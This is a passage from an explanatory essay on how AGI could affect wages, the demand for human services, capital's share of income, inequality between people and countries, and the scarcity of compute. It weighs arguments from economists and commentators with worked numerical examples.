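| | AI can do neither job | AI can do bookkeeping | AI can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 9.8 | 25 |
| Bookkeeper's wage | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Plumber's wage | 0.5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| All wages | 1 | 4.95 | 1.25 |

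When AI learns bookkeeping, the bookkeeper's wage falls by 90 percent. The plumber's wage rises almost tenfold, because bookkeeping is now abundant and only one person can do the plumbing that has to go with it. When AI learns plumbing too, the plumber's wage falls by 80 percent. Total wages fall by three-quarters, though they stay above their original level of 1, as the proof requires. A plumber who had taken out a mortgage based on the higher wage would struggle to repay it.

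Smith also worries about this kind of disruption. He imagines AI taking over medicine for a decade and then switching to more valuable work, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

Nobody knows which path the real economy will follow, and it could mix the two. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like a shortage of algorithms. He points to the building trades, where workers on American data centers earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32 percent more than those on other projects. That is weak evidence, because a construction boom would raise electricians' pay even if AI had automated nothing. Pay splits in a similar way in the most extreme scenario Korinek and colleagues consider for 2030, with wages in cognitive occupations 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI while other wages grow faster.

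People who do physical work, such as plumbers, could earn good wages for a long time. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, often take far more compute than things they find hard, such as mathematics. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model by assuming that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. In the model, if compute grows by 22 percent a year, AI can take over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. In the decades between, labor's share of income is around one half.

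After that it goes to zero, as in the original model. Labor keeps a share forever only if AI can never do some essential physical task at any cost, or if compute stops growing. The length of the delay also depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, Bara's 92 years would shrink to about 27.

Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate the whole transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, AI takes over tasks in order of difficulty while investment builds up the stock of machines.

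- If some tasks always remain and AI takes over 1 percent of them a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep rising.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before AI reaches the last tasks. Output then grows by 18 percent a year.
- If AI needs only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly takes over most tasks but leaves a long tail, wages collapse and start growing again around year 9, once there are enough machines to make human work scarce again.

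Restrepo's result that total wages cannot fall and the wage collapse described here use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which plentiful capital has already made workers scarce and well paid. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. The drop from 4.95 to 1.25 in the example is the same sort of collapse. Wages could therefore fall far below what people earn today even if Restrepo's proof is correct.

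### Tools and quality

The no-AGI zone works so neatly because its workers need nothing but their skills. A real plumber needs a van.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which investors can put capital into robots that work alone or into equipment for people. When robots become more productive, investors move capital from equipment to robots until both earn the same return. People then have less equipment and produce less. If equipment and labor contribute equally to what people produce, doubling the robots' productivity halves wages, unless the technology that people use improves just as much. Moving to a no-AGI zone wouldn't prevent the fall in wages, because employers there would still have to outbid robot firms for equipment such as vans.

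The blogger Steve Newman raises a related problem in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a 2024 reply to Smith. Most jobs use something valuable besides labor, and AI may make better use of it. Once AI drives more safely than people, a delivery firm has good reason not to let a person drive its van, however low the wage. Newman also doubts that anyone would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate.

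Smith's argument provides a partial answer, since the AI surgeon may be so valuable elsewhere that most patients can't afford one, and a human surgeon is much better than none. But Restrepo's formula treats worse work as less work, so enough slow workers equal one fast one. That assumption is reasonable for bookkeeping but much less so for surgery, where five mediocre surgeons can't replace an excellent one.

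Newman adds that hiring a person takes effort. For many jobs, AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain the task to a human, let alone find someone suitable and agree on a price. Restrepo's model leaves out these costs. If dealing with the bookkeeper cost more than 0.25, nobody would offer the job. I expect these costs to matter most for small tasks and least for jobs that one person holds for years.

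### Land, energy and horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith notes that feed was getting cheaper, but horses also needed people's time and urban land for stables. Both had become more valuable for other purposes, so keeping a horse cost more than its work was worth.

People and AI both need energy, and much of it comes from equipment that takes up land. Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He thinks most governments would step in before people starved. Newman points out that this is a prediction about politics and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

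The comparison with horses has limits. Trammell and Korinek observe that total spending on horses has gone up and down since the car arrived but has not approached zero. This suggests that demand for old-fashioned services can last, although horses never received any of the money and their numbers still fell. More importantly, people can own land and vote. Restrepo argues that even if the supply of land were fixed, wages and income from land together would still rise with AGI. A worker who owned a field might gain overall, while one who rented a flat could face both lower wages and higher rent.

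The importance of energy and land depends on how easily they can be turned into compute. In an email exchange he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked Smith why someone who wanted only to maximize wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing slow human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Compute is limited at any given moment, but in the long run all resources could go into making more of it.

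Smith's best evidence against this is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. Newman answered that the world could keep building chip factories despite the expense, using the previous generation's design if necessary, and Smith agreed.

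Newman and Smith ended up disagreeing less than when they began. Both accept that there should be plenty of work if something naturally limits the amount of AI, or if the law limits energy for data centers. Sharing out wealth would also help, since people would then not need jobs. Without any of these, and with AI able to replace every human skill, a large part of the population could become very poor. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit, while Smith thinks it depends on the technology.

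### Wages below subsistence

The most pessimistic case about pay is Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025). AGI that can replace any worker in effect enormously increases the supply of labor. If the number of machines and factories grows just as fast, wages need not fall. But the amount of land cannot grow with them, so each worker, human or artificial, has less land to work with and adds less to output.

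Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations had to live off a fixed amount of farmland, which kept most people poor. But if wages fell below what people needed to live, some died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered, so the cost of survival set a floor on wages. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running the AI, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett doesn't think comparative advantage prevents wages from falling too low to live on. The principle implies that people and AI both gain from trading with each other, but people's gain could be too small to buy enough food. He is right on this narrow point, and Smith's example doesn't contradict him.

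The size of the effect is harder to judge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend. In Barnett's formula, if that share stayed at 5 percent and technology did not change, each tenfold increase in labor and capital together would lower wages by about 11 percent. Halving wages would take a millionfold increase, so the threat is not immediate. But Restrepo cites a long-run limit for compute of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, 33 tenfold increases above the estimate for today. If labor and capital grew that much, wages would fall to about 2 percent of their starting level.

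The 5 percent could also be wrong for such an economy. If land and energy proved hard to replace, their owners' share would rise toward 100 percent and wages would fall much sooner. Korinek and Suh find that with a fixed resource that has a 10 percent share, wages peak after about ten years even in their mildest scenario, where some tasks always remain for people. Their simulation leaves out improvements in technology, which would push wages up.

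Barnett expects better technology to outweigh the scarcity of land for many years. He argues that it can't do so forever, because even 1 percent growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth must end within 30,000 years, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next hundred. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years of 2025, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The 20-year figure depends more on a shortage of equipment than of land, since AI workers might multiply much faster than railroads and factories.

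These odds are about wages, but Barnett is fairly optimistic about living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they also have other income, such as from investments. They published the essay at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in predicting that most people will benefit.

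## Would customers keep paying for work done by people?

Restrepo's model leaves out customers who insist on a person however good the machine is. If there are enough such customers, people could keep earning money from work that machines do just as well.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas bases an optimistic forecast on that possibility. He calls goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them the "relational sector". His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and tailoring, some of which Restrepo would call supplementary work. A job can also become relational as AI takes over the rest of it. Imas told Patel that doctors now spend much of their time on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If AI did all that work and patients would still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a doctor, he would count the job as relational.

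### From farms to services

Imas argues that automation lowers the price of commodities, by which he means goods whose maker doesn't matter to the buyer. The same income then buys more, so people are in effect richer. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on things they want a person to provide, so jobs shift toward that work.

His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Americans eat more than they did then, but people can only eat so much. As food became cheap, its share of spending fell, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Economists call such shifts between sectors structural change.

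Spending can shift toward services for two reasons, and a small example can show the difference between them. Suppose an hour's work produces either one shirt or one haircut, and a household with 20 hours' wages to spend buys 10 of each, so half of its money goes on haircuts.

- **Baumol's cost disease.** Shirts become ten times quicker to make, but a haircut still takes an hour. Barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in the shirt factory, or they would leave, so one haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If the household still wants one shirt per haircut, it can afford about 18 of each, and haircuts take up 91 percent of its spending.
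- **The income effect.** Both jobs become twice as quick, so a haircut still costs the same as a shirt. The household can now afford 40 items. It has enough shirts after 12 and spends the rest on 28 haircuts, which take up 70 percent of its spending.

Baumol's effect would disappear if machines cut hair as cheaply as they made shirts. The income effect could remain even then, if richer people still wanted a human barber. Imas therefore relies mainly on the income effect.

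Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated the size of each effect from postwar data on 39 countries. Income effects explain over 73 percent of their model's predicted movement of workers between farming, manufacturing and services. Imas quotes "over 75%", the figure in an earlier version. Prices explain only 2 percent of the shift between farming and manufacturing, but 27 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services, which matters more here. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model of demand, had found income and prices about equally important.

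Comin and colleagues found that among American households, a 10 percent rise in total spending goes with a rise of about 12 percent in spending on services, 8 percent in spending on manufactured goods and 4 percent in spending on farm products. The differences are similar among richer and poorer households, so the shift toward services seems to continue as people get richer.

But services include streaming, banking and phone contracts, so people can spend more on them without paying to interact with a person. The household data in Hubmer (2023), *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, are closer to the evidence Imas needs. They show that households with higher incomes spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. This still doesn't quite show that they prefer work done by people. A hotel room takes a lot of labor, for example, but most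 guests never meet the cleaner and might not mind if a robot did the cleaning.

Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive attributed the company's improvement to handwritten notes on cups, but also to ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the baristas.

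### T-shirts and art prints

Imas expects demand for relational goods to keep growing because people want things that others want and can't have. This desire is hard to satisfy because there is always someone else to outdo.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea by offering 118 people a custom T-shirt. Each bidder wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that price paid it and got a shirt, so nobody gained by bidding less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die and publicly barred a few people from bidding. The median bid among the rest was $5, double the $2.50 in sessions where everyone could bid, and the average bid was nearly 50 percent higher. There were enough shirts for all the bidders, so they weren't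 competing for a limited supply. In a later study with an art print, the median bid rose by 50 percent when 40 of the 100 participants would lose the chance to buy.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. People bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and in how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and of AI-made work by 21 percent. Imas thinks people regard anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies there are.

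The 44 percent figure compares a unique human-made print with a human-made print that has many copies, so it doesn't measure how much more people pay for human work than for AI work. The T-shirt result doesn't depend on a human maker. A beach house could satisfy the same desire for exclusivity without employing anyone, and so could a large amount of compute if compute became a status symbol.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested more directly whether people will pay extra for human work, in an experiment with 654 participants. Those who knew that AI had written a story found it less authentic and less evocative, but would give up as much of their study pay to finish it as other readers would. Yet 40 percent of participants said they would pay less for AI-written work, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). People's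 stated preference for human work may therefore be a poor guide to what they will pay.

There is also some evidence from a real market. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI-generated pictures, which it labeled. Goldberg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that their results suggest AI images are substitutes for human-made ones. So creative work isn't automatically relational, though this doesn't refute Imas, since someone who needs a picture for a brochure has little reason to care who made it.

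Art prints are weak evidence about demand for human nurses or teachers. A print costs little, and part of its appeal is that other people don't have it. Patients mostly want to get better, and an insurer or the government often pays. Few parents would value a teacher more because other children couldn't have the same one. An AI nurse might also make fewer mistakes than a human one, which would matter more than who made a picture. But frightened patients may value a nurse's kindness far more than art buyers value an artist's signature.

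The price difference could also be much larger than in any of these experiments. If an AI tutor costs $1 an hour and a human tutor costs $40, parents will choose the human only if they value the human presence itself at $39 an hour or more. Even if the AI tutor became free, that premium would rise only to $40. Richer parents might pay it gladly, but nobody has measured how many would.

### The Mongolian economist

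Trammell agrees that even a mild taste for human work could keep labor's share high, but he doubts that it will. He explains both views in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using formulas like this one for a person's satisfaction:

satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, and L is the amount of human services. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could provide, however many a person had. The most that human services could provide is 1, so if N is 10, they could provide at most a tenth of the maximum satisfaction from machine-made goods.

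Each extra unit of K adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices reflect what the last unit adds. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services when L stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labor's share if N stays at 10 | Labor's share if N grows along with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If the number of different goods, N, stays at 10, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on work done by other people. If inventors keep adding new goods, machine-made goods stay worth buying and labor's share shrinks.

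Trammell expects N to keep rising. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when there was little to buy besides horses, cheese and yurts. The economist might have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses they could use, but a song would still take a singer, so Mongolians would end up spending all their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. AI could speed up such inventions and then make the new goods without human help.

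Being unique hasn't protected most products from new competitors. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though the company controls the supply and many people are attached to the brand. Trammell grants that human work may be an exception, since people spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching bots.

New goods haven't always hurt labor, however. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) attribute labor's large share of income after centuries of automation to a shift in demand toward ever more sophisticated goods. That is less reassuring about AGI, because machines could make the new goods as soon as they were invented.

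Trammell also points out that human services take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even for free. As machine-made entertainment, travel and food improve, spending an evening on the human versions means giving up something better, so people might want less of them at any price.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong example. The sectors he has in mind, such as education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He adds that today's billionaires can buy any machine-made product but still spend heavily on handmade clothes and food. Trammell answers in a comment on the essay that today's rich may be no better a guide to future spending than the rich of medieval England would have been to ours, since the rich of any period can choose only from what exists.

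They also read Hubmer's findings differently. For Imas, the main lesson is that growth increases demand for labor-intensive goods. Trammell emphasizes that the American labor share fell anyway, because people kept finding new uses for capital.

Trammell has the better argument about labor's share of income, since Imas's argument holds only if new machine-made goods appear more slowly or many of the new goods involve people. Imas's argument about jobs is stronger, because millions of people could teach and nurse for good pay even if labor's share were tiny. Trammell thinks wages may well rise, though he doesn't rule out their falling to zero.

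### Who would be the customers?

Only people want to be served by human baristas. Patel describes a machine economy in which automated firms build factories, do research and buy from one another without buying any human services. When people buy machine-made goods, their money goes to these firms, and it returns to human workers only if the firms' owners spend it on human work.

Under full automation, profits that owners reinvested would pay only for machines. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centers. Imas replied that past tycoons mostly wanted admiration and ended up buying things and building libraries. He also expects returns on new machines to fall once people have enough of what the machines produce, which would encourage owners to spend. But he had no answer to the possibility that most of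 the wealth ends up with a few owners who only want to accumulate more.

Even owners who like spending have limited time. Someone a thousand times richer than a teacher can't take a thousand times as many tennis lessons. Imas accepts that time is a constraint, so the size of the relational sector would depend partly on how many people had money to spend, not only on the total amount.

Imas argues only that human work would remain a substantial part of rich economies, which is a narrower claim than some of his readers assume. He says labor's share of income may well shrink, and that much of total income could go to land, energy and compute. He is more worried about poor countries that export commodities. If automated factories in rich countries made the same goods, these exporters would lose their customers, and their people might never get the higher incomes that are supposed to pay for more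 teachers and cooks.

### The missing data

Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say which jobs are relational. He suggests asking people what they would pay for a fully automated service, and what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks. For example, a clinic could offer the same diagnosis from a screen or from a doctor. Given what Abel and Johnson found, participants should have to spend real money. Economists would also need to know how demand for each service responds to its price, and which jobs are appearing and disappearing, but O*NET, the main American database of job tasks, is rarely up to date.

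Such experiments could test whether people will pay for a human nurse today, but, as Patel pointed out, they couldn't measure demand for products that don't exist yet. Trammell's argument depends on those products. The best test of that argument may be to follow rich households for years and see whether they spend a smaller share of their money on human services as new AI products appear.

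## Who would receive the income if machines did most of the work?

Whatever share of income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. The size of that shift depends on how well machines can work without people as the number of machines grows. Who gains depends on who owns these assets, and ownership is far less equal than pay.

### How easily machines replace workers

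Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace workers with equipment. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of renting equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5.

The elasticity also determines how far each machine's earnings fall when machines become plentiful. Suppose capital receives a third of national income, so that owners get $1 for every $2 in wages, and suppose capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same.

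- **Elasticity of 0.5.** Extra machines are of little use without extra people, so what a machine earns, relative to a worker's wage, falls to a hundredth of its old level. Owners have ten times as many machines but get only 10 cents for every $2 in wages. The capital share falls to about 5 percent.
- **Elasticity of 2.** What a machine earns, relative to a worker's wage, falls only to about a third of its old level. Owners get $3.16 for every $2 in wages, and the capital share rises to about 61 percent.

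If capital per worker grows by a factor of x and the elasticity is σ, the ratio of owners' income to wages is multiplied by x^(1 − 1/σ), so the ratio stays constant when σ is 1.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Capital share with 10 times the capital | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Capital share with 100 times the capital | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
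| Wage with 10 times the capital (start = 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Wage with 100 times the capital (start = 1) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Wages rise in every column because more machinery makes workers more productive. After a hundredfold increase in machinery, total output is 16 times as large with an elasticity of 2, but only 1.5 times as large with an elasticity of 0.5. Workers therefore earn more in the first case, even though they receive only a sixth of all income, compared with nearly all of it in the second.

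### Why Piketty may have been wrong about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better money managers and a wider choice of investments.

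*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows as the rich accumulate capital was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Concentrated ownership matters only if the asset earns a large share of national income. Two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots earn so little of that income. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, rich people who accumulate capital drive down its return and raise wages, so inequality from this source corrects itself.

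Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They add that inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck.

Piketty's evidence came mainly from Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce in the mid-20th century and its share of income fell. An elasticity below 1 predicts that the share would rise. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital heavily then, and that the pattern reverses in an analysis that adjusts for depreciation and excludes housing. Piketty has never accepted the framework behind this criticism. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he rejects the basic model and adds that things would be "almost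 as bad" even if it were true.

### Why he may be right about the future

The correction works only while machines need people. If robots could build and run robot factories, another robot would still be useful no matter how many there were. The elasticity would then be well above 1, and Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to rise toward 100 percent, though they don't say when.

People's incomes would then depend on their wealth. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

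Shares in companies, which would probably gain most from automation, are even more concentrated. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the stock that households held, and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. The poorer half owned 1 percent. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where the Gini coefficient for income might settle. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

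It would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 8 percent, the first family is about six times as rich after a century. Until now, wages have worked against this divergence. Young people can earn and save until they catch up with their elders, and a talented founder can become richer than people who inherited their wealth. Under full automation, the entrepreneurs would be machines that investors own, and an heir who spent the family money could never earn it back.

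### Private firms and ordinary houses

In 2025 Trammell and Patel also expected small savers to miss many of the best investments. Private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy, held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by 2025. Much of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and the firm prefers not to reveal. Unlike someone saving for retirement, a large investor can send experts to examine it.

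Trammell sounded less worried when he spoke to Patel in 2026. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon, and that AI could reduce the cost of the disclosures required of listed companies. Who receives the income also depends on whether AI companies keep the gains from AI. Imas compared electricity, which mostly benefited its users, with social media, where most of the profit went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a low-fee fund that holds shares in every listed company would capture much of the gain.

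Many Americans own a home but little stock. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, but Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house a poor hedge against automation. Such a house isn't used to make chips, robots or energy, and very rich people who might bid up the price of a beautiful beach won't compete for family homes around Kansas City. The land under the house doesn't help much either, because most of a home's value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

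Trammell and Patel expect that closeness to become less valuable, which makes sense only if Imas is wrong about the relational sector. If people still earn a living by teaching, nursing and serving one another, they will pay to live near their customers. A house also saves its owner from paying rent, whatever happens to its price, so it can still be worth owning even though it is a poor substitute for shares.

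### Poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Many of their workers produce little because they lack good equipment and methods, so importing both brings large gains. Garment factories open in poor countries because people there will sew for lower wages.

If robots can sew more cheaply than people, clothing factories can go anywhere, and a large workforce no longer attracts them. Trammell and Patel write that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person would stay proportional to the capital per person it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, and American firms already build data centers in the Gulf states partly because energy is plentiful there. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including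 about half of those in South Africa.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht similarly fears that most countries that don't build their own leading AI models will, by default, bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits (Reed 2026, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*).

In the interview with Patel, Trammell advises such countries to start buying shares in the companies that stand to gain. If machines become productive enough to replace most workers, returns should be high and machine-made goods cheap, so even modest savings could soon buy a lot. But the poorest countries have the least to invest. Imas sees some hope in open models, which anyone can download and run. If these stay only months behind the best models, Nigerian firms could use AI as they use electricity. Nigeria has skipped a stage of development before, and mobile banking is now much more common there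 than in Germany.

### A rising share is not a share of 100 percent

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) he objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from a rising share to one of 100 percent. The share could instead climb to 60 or 70 percent and stop, and wages would still matter.

The capital share would stop rising because people invest only while the return is high enough. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on a machine falls as machines multiply, but never below a third of its starting level. Suppose it starts at 12 percent a year, so the floor is 4 percent. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, investors need 8 percent. The return falls to that level once capital per worker has quadrupled. Investors then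 replace only what wears out, and the capital share stays at 50 percent.

In this model, the share can approach 100 percent only if the floor is higher than the return investors need. AI could raise the floor by making machines more productive, but Albrecht argues that fast progress also raises the return investors need, because a working chip loses value when a better one comes out. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, which he considers plausible, investors need a 33 percent return, and the floor in the example would have to be more than eight times as high. He grants that robots building robots would make new machines cheaper, which works in the other direction, and says he has no idea which effect would be stronger.

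He also mentions a quicker way for labor's share to reach zero. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, he says, human work would become worthless no matter how much capital there was. This claim is too strong, because people and compute are interchangeable in the bottleneck work of Restrepo's model, and the plumber still earns a wage.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar criticism. According to Albrecht, Krier also thinks Trammell and Patel describe a knife-edge, an outcome that occurs only if conditions are exactly right. In remarks the blogger Zvi quotes in *Dos Capital*, Krier says that such forecasts build one assumption on another, and that changing any of them could alter the result. He finds these forecasts interesting but rarely a good enough reason to act now.

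The term "knife-edge" exaggerates the problem. In Albrecht's own model, any floor above the return investors need is enough, so the condition is more like a threshold that AI might or might not meet. Krier's broader warning is harder to answer, because Trammell and Patel's argument requires several things to be true at once, including some about the distant future.

### What the two sides assume

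Albrecht and his opponents are partly discussing different periods. Trammell and Patel start from full automation, when capital is abundant and machines can make everything people want or a close substitute. Albrecht starts from the present economy and asks how it could get there. Zvi objects that asking how easily capital replaces labor makes little sense in a world where it has already done so. This is fair if the question is about the endpoint, but the transition also matters because people will have to live through the decades it takes.

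The difference between a capital share of 70 percent and one of 100 percent matters enormously to people who live on wages, who would receive part of the remaining 30 percent of income in the first case and nothing in the second. It matters less for how much the richest receive. If all capital income were distributed as household stock ownership is now, the richest 1 percent would get 18 percent of national income from capital when the capital share is one third, 38 percent when it is 70 percent, and 54 percent when it is 100 percent. These figures are too high, because people own houses and small businesses more evenly than stock. Trammell says in his essay for Forethought that a labor share stuck below 5 percent would have much the same consequences as one of zero.

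Both sides also assume that people will still own the capital, which Zvi doubts. He argues that if AI systems could hold property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly everything, and he sees no reason to expect today's property rights to survive such a change anyway. He is also less troubled by inequality itself, and would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging even if other people owned galaxies. He worries more that great wealth buys political power.

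Policy conclusions also depend on these assumptions. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme, but Albrecht expects workers to pay much of that tax through lower wages.

### A smaller share can mean higher pay

Wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, as they did on the imaginary island of 100 workers. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) work out when automation has this effect. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share, so it rises if output per hour grows enough to make up for the smaller share.

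Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises wages when labor's share is above that level and lowers them when it is below. They estimate that labor's share is above that level in the United States and the eleven other industrialized countries they studied. In the American data, a labor share 1 percent lower, such as 59.4 percent instead of 60, goes with wages about 2.4 percent higher. They estimate that the falling labor share accounts for 16 percent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019.

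These estimates are less reliable than the theorem. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the unit of measurement. With American capital counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the formula would associate a lower labor share with lower wages.

The results also do not extend to full automation. With a fixed amount of capital, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point further automation must reduce pay. The data come from economies that still needed workers almost everywhere. The theorem also assumes competition. If labor's share falls because a few dominant firms charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with it.

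Autor and Kausik don't see their result as a reason to ignore inequality. Higher pay might let workers buy shares and collect some of the growing income from capital. But Autor and Kausik fear for democracy if workers own little of that capital, because many countries that depend on minerals have a few very rich families and weak democratic institutions. They cite Norway as an exception because it invests its oil money for its citizens.

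### When money can buy talent

Capital might also become more useful to its owners, apart from the income it earns. The writer Rudolf Laine argues that it is surprisingly hard to buy results with money today, because results depend on talented people. Such people are rare, and investors without the same skills often can't recognize them. Many also care more about their work than about the highest offer. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had far more money for most of its history. SpaceX has still achieved far more.

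Rich people and companies now have to find the right people and persuade them to join, because no one can copy a brilliant engineer. If AI could replace any worker, anyone who could pay for the chips could instead run thousands of copies of a brilliant AI engineer.

This would remove the usual ways for people without money to get ahead. A founder with a good idea can now get funding because investors need the founder. If AI could run companies, a venture capital fund could start hundreds of them without founders. Scientists would lose their route to success once AI did better research, and writers with new ideas would have to compete with huge numbers of machine-made ones. Laine thinks politics might change least, because voters will probably still want people to represent them. He fears a society where everyone is comfortable but people's positions depend on what their families owned when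 AI arrived.

Cheap AI expertise would help people with small savings too. Someone with $5,000 could hire experts that only a large company can afford today, and Laine agrees that current AI makes it easier to start a business. But if everyone can hire the same AI expert, skill would no longer give a newcomer an advantage over a richer rival, and the rival could hire more copies.

Laine's argument is weaker if "capital" means whatever assets people own now. Once talent is cheap, something else will limit what people can do, and its owners will gain most. A family with a fortune in office buildings could fall behind one that owns power stations or chips.

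## Why might compute become the scarce good?

If AI made talent cheap, the compute that runs the AI might become the next limit on what people could do. The argument that compute would then determine people's position has five steps.

1. Automated production meets most people's material needs cheaply.
2. AGI can turn compute into labor, research, persuasion or money.
3. There is only so much compute at any moment, so each use of it displaces another.
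4. Some uses are contests, in which only relative amounts count.
5. A person's position therefore depends on how much compute that person can direct.

The second and third steps are about what makes compute valuable. The fourth and fifth are about rank, which would matter even if nobody were poor.

### Who holds this view

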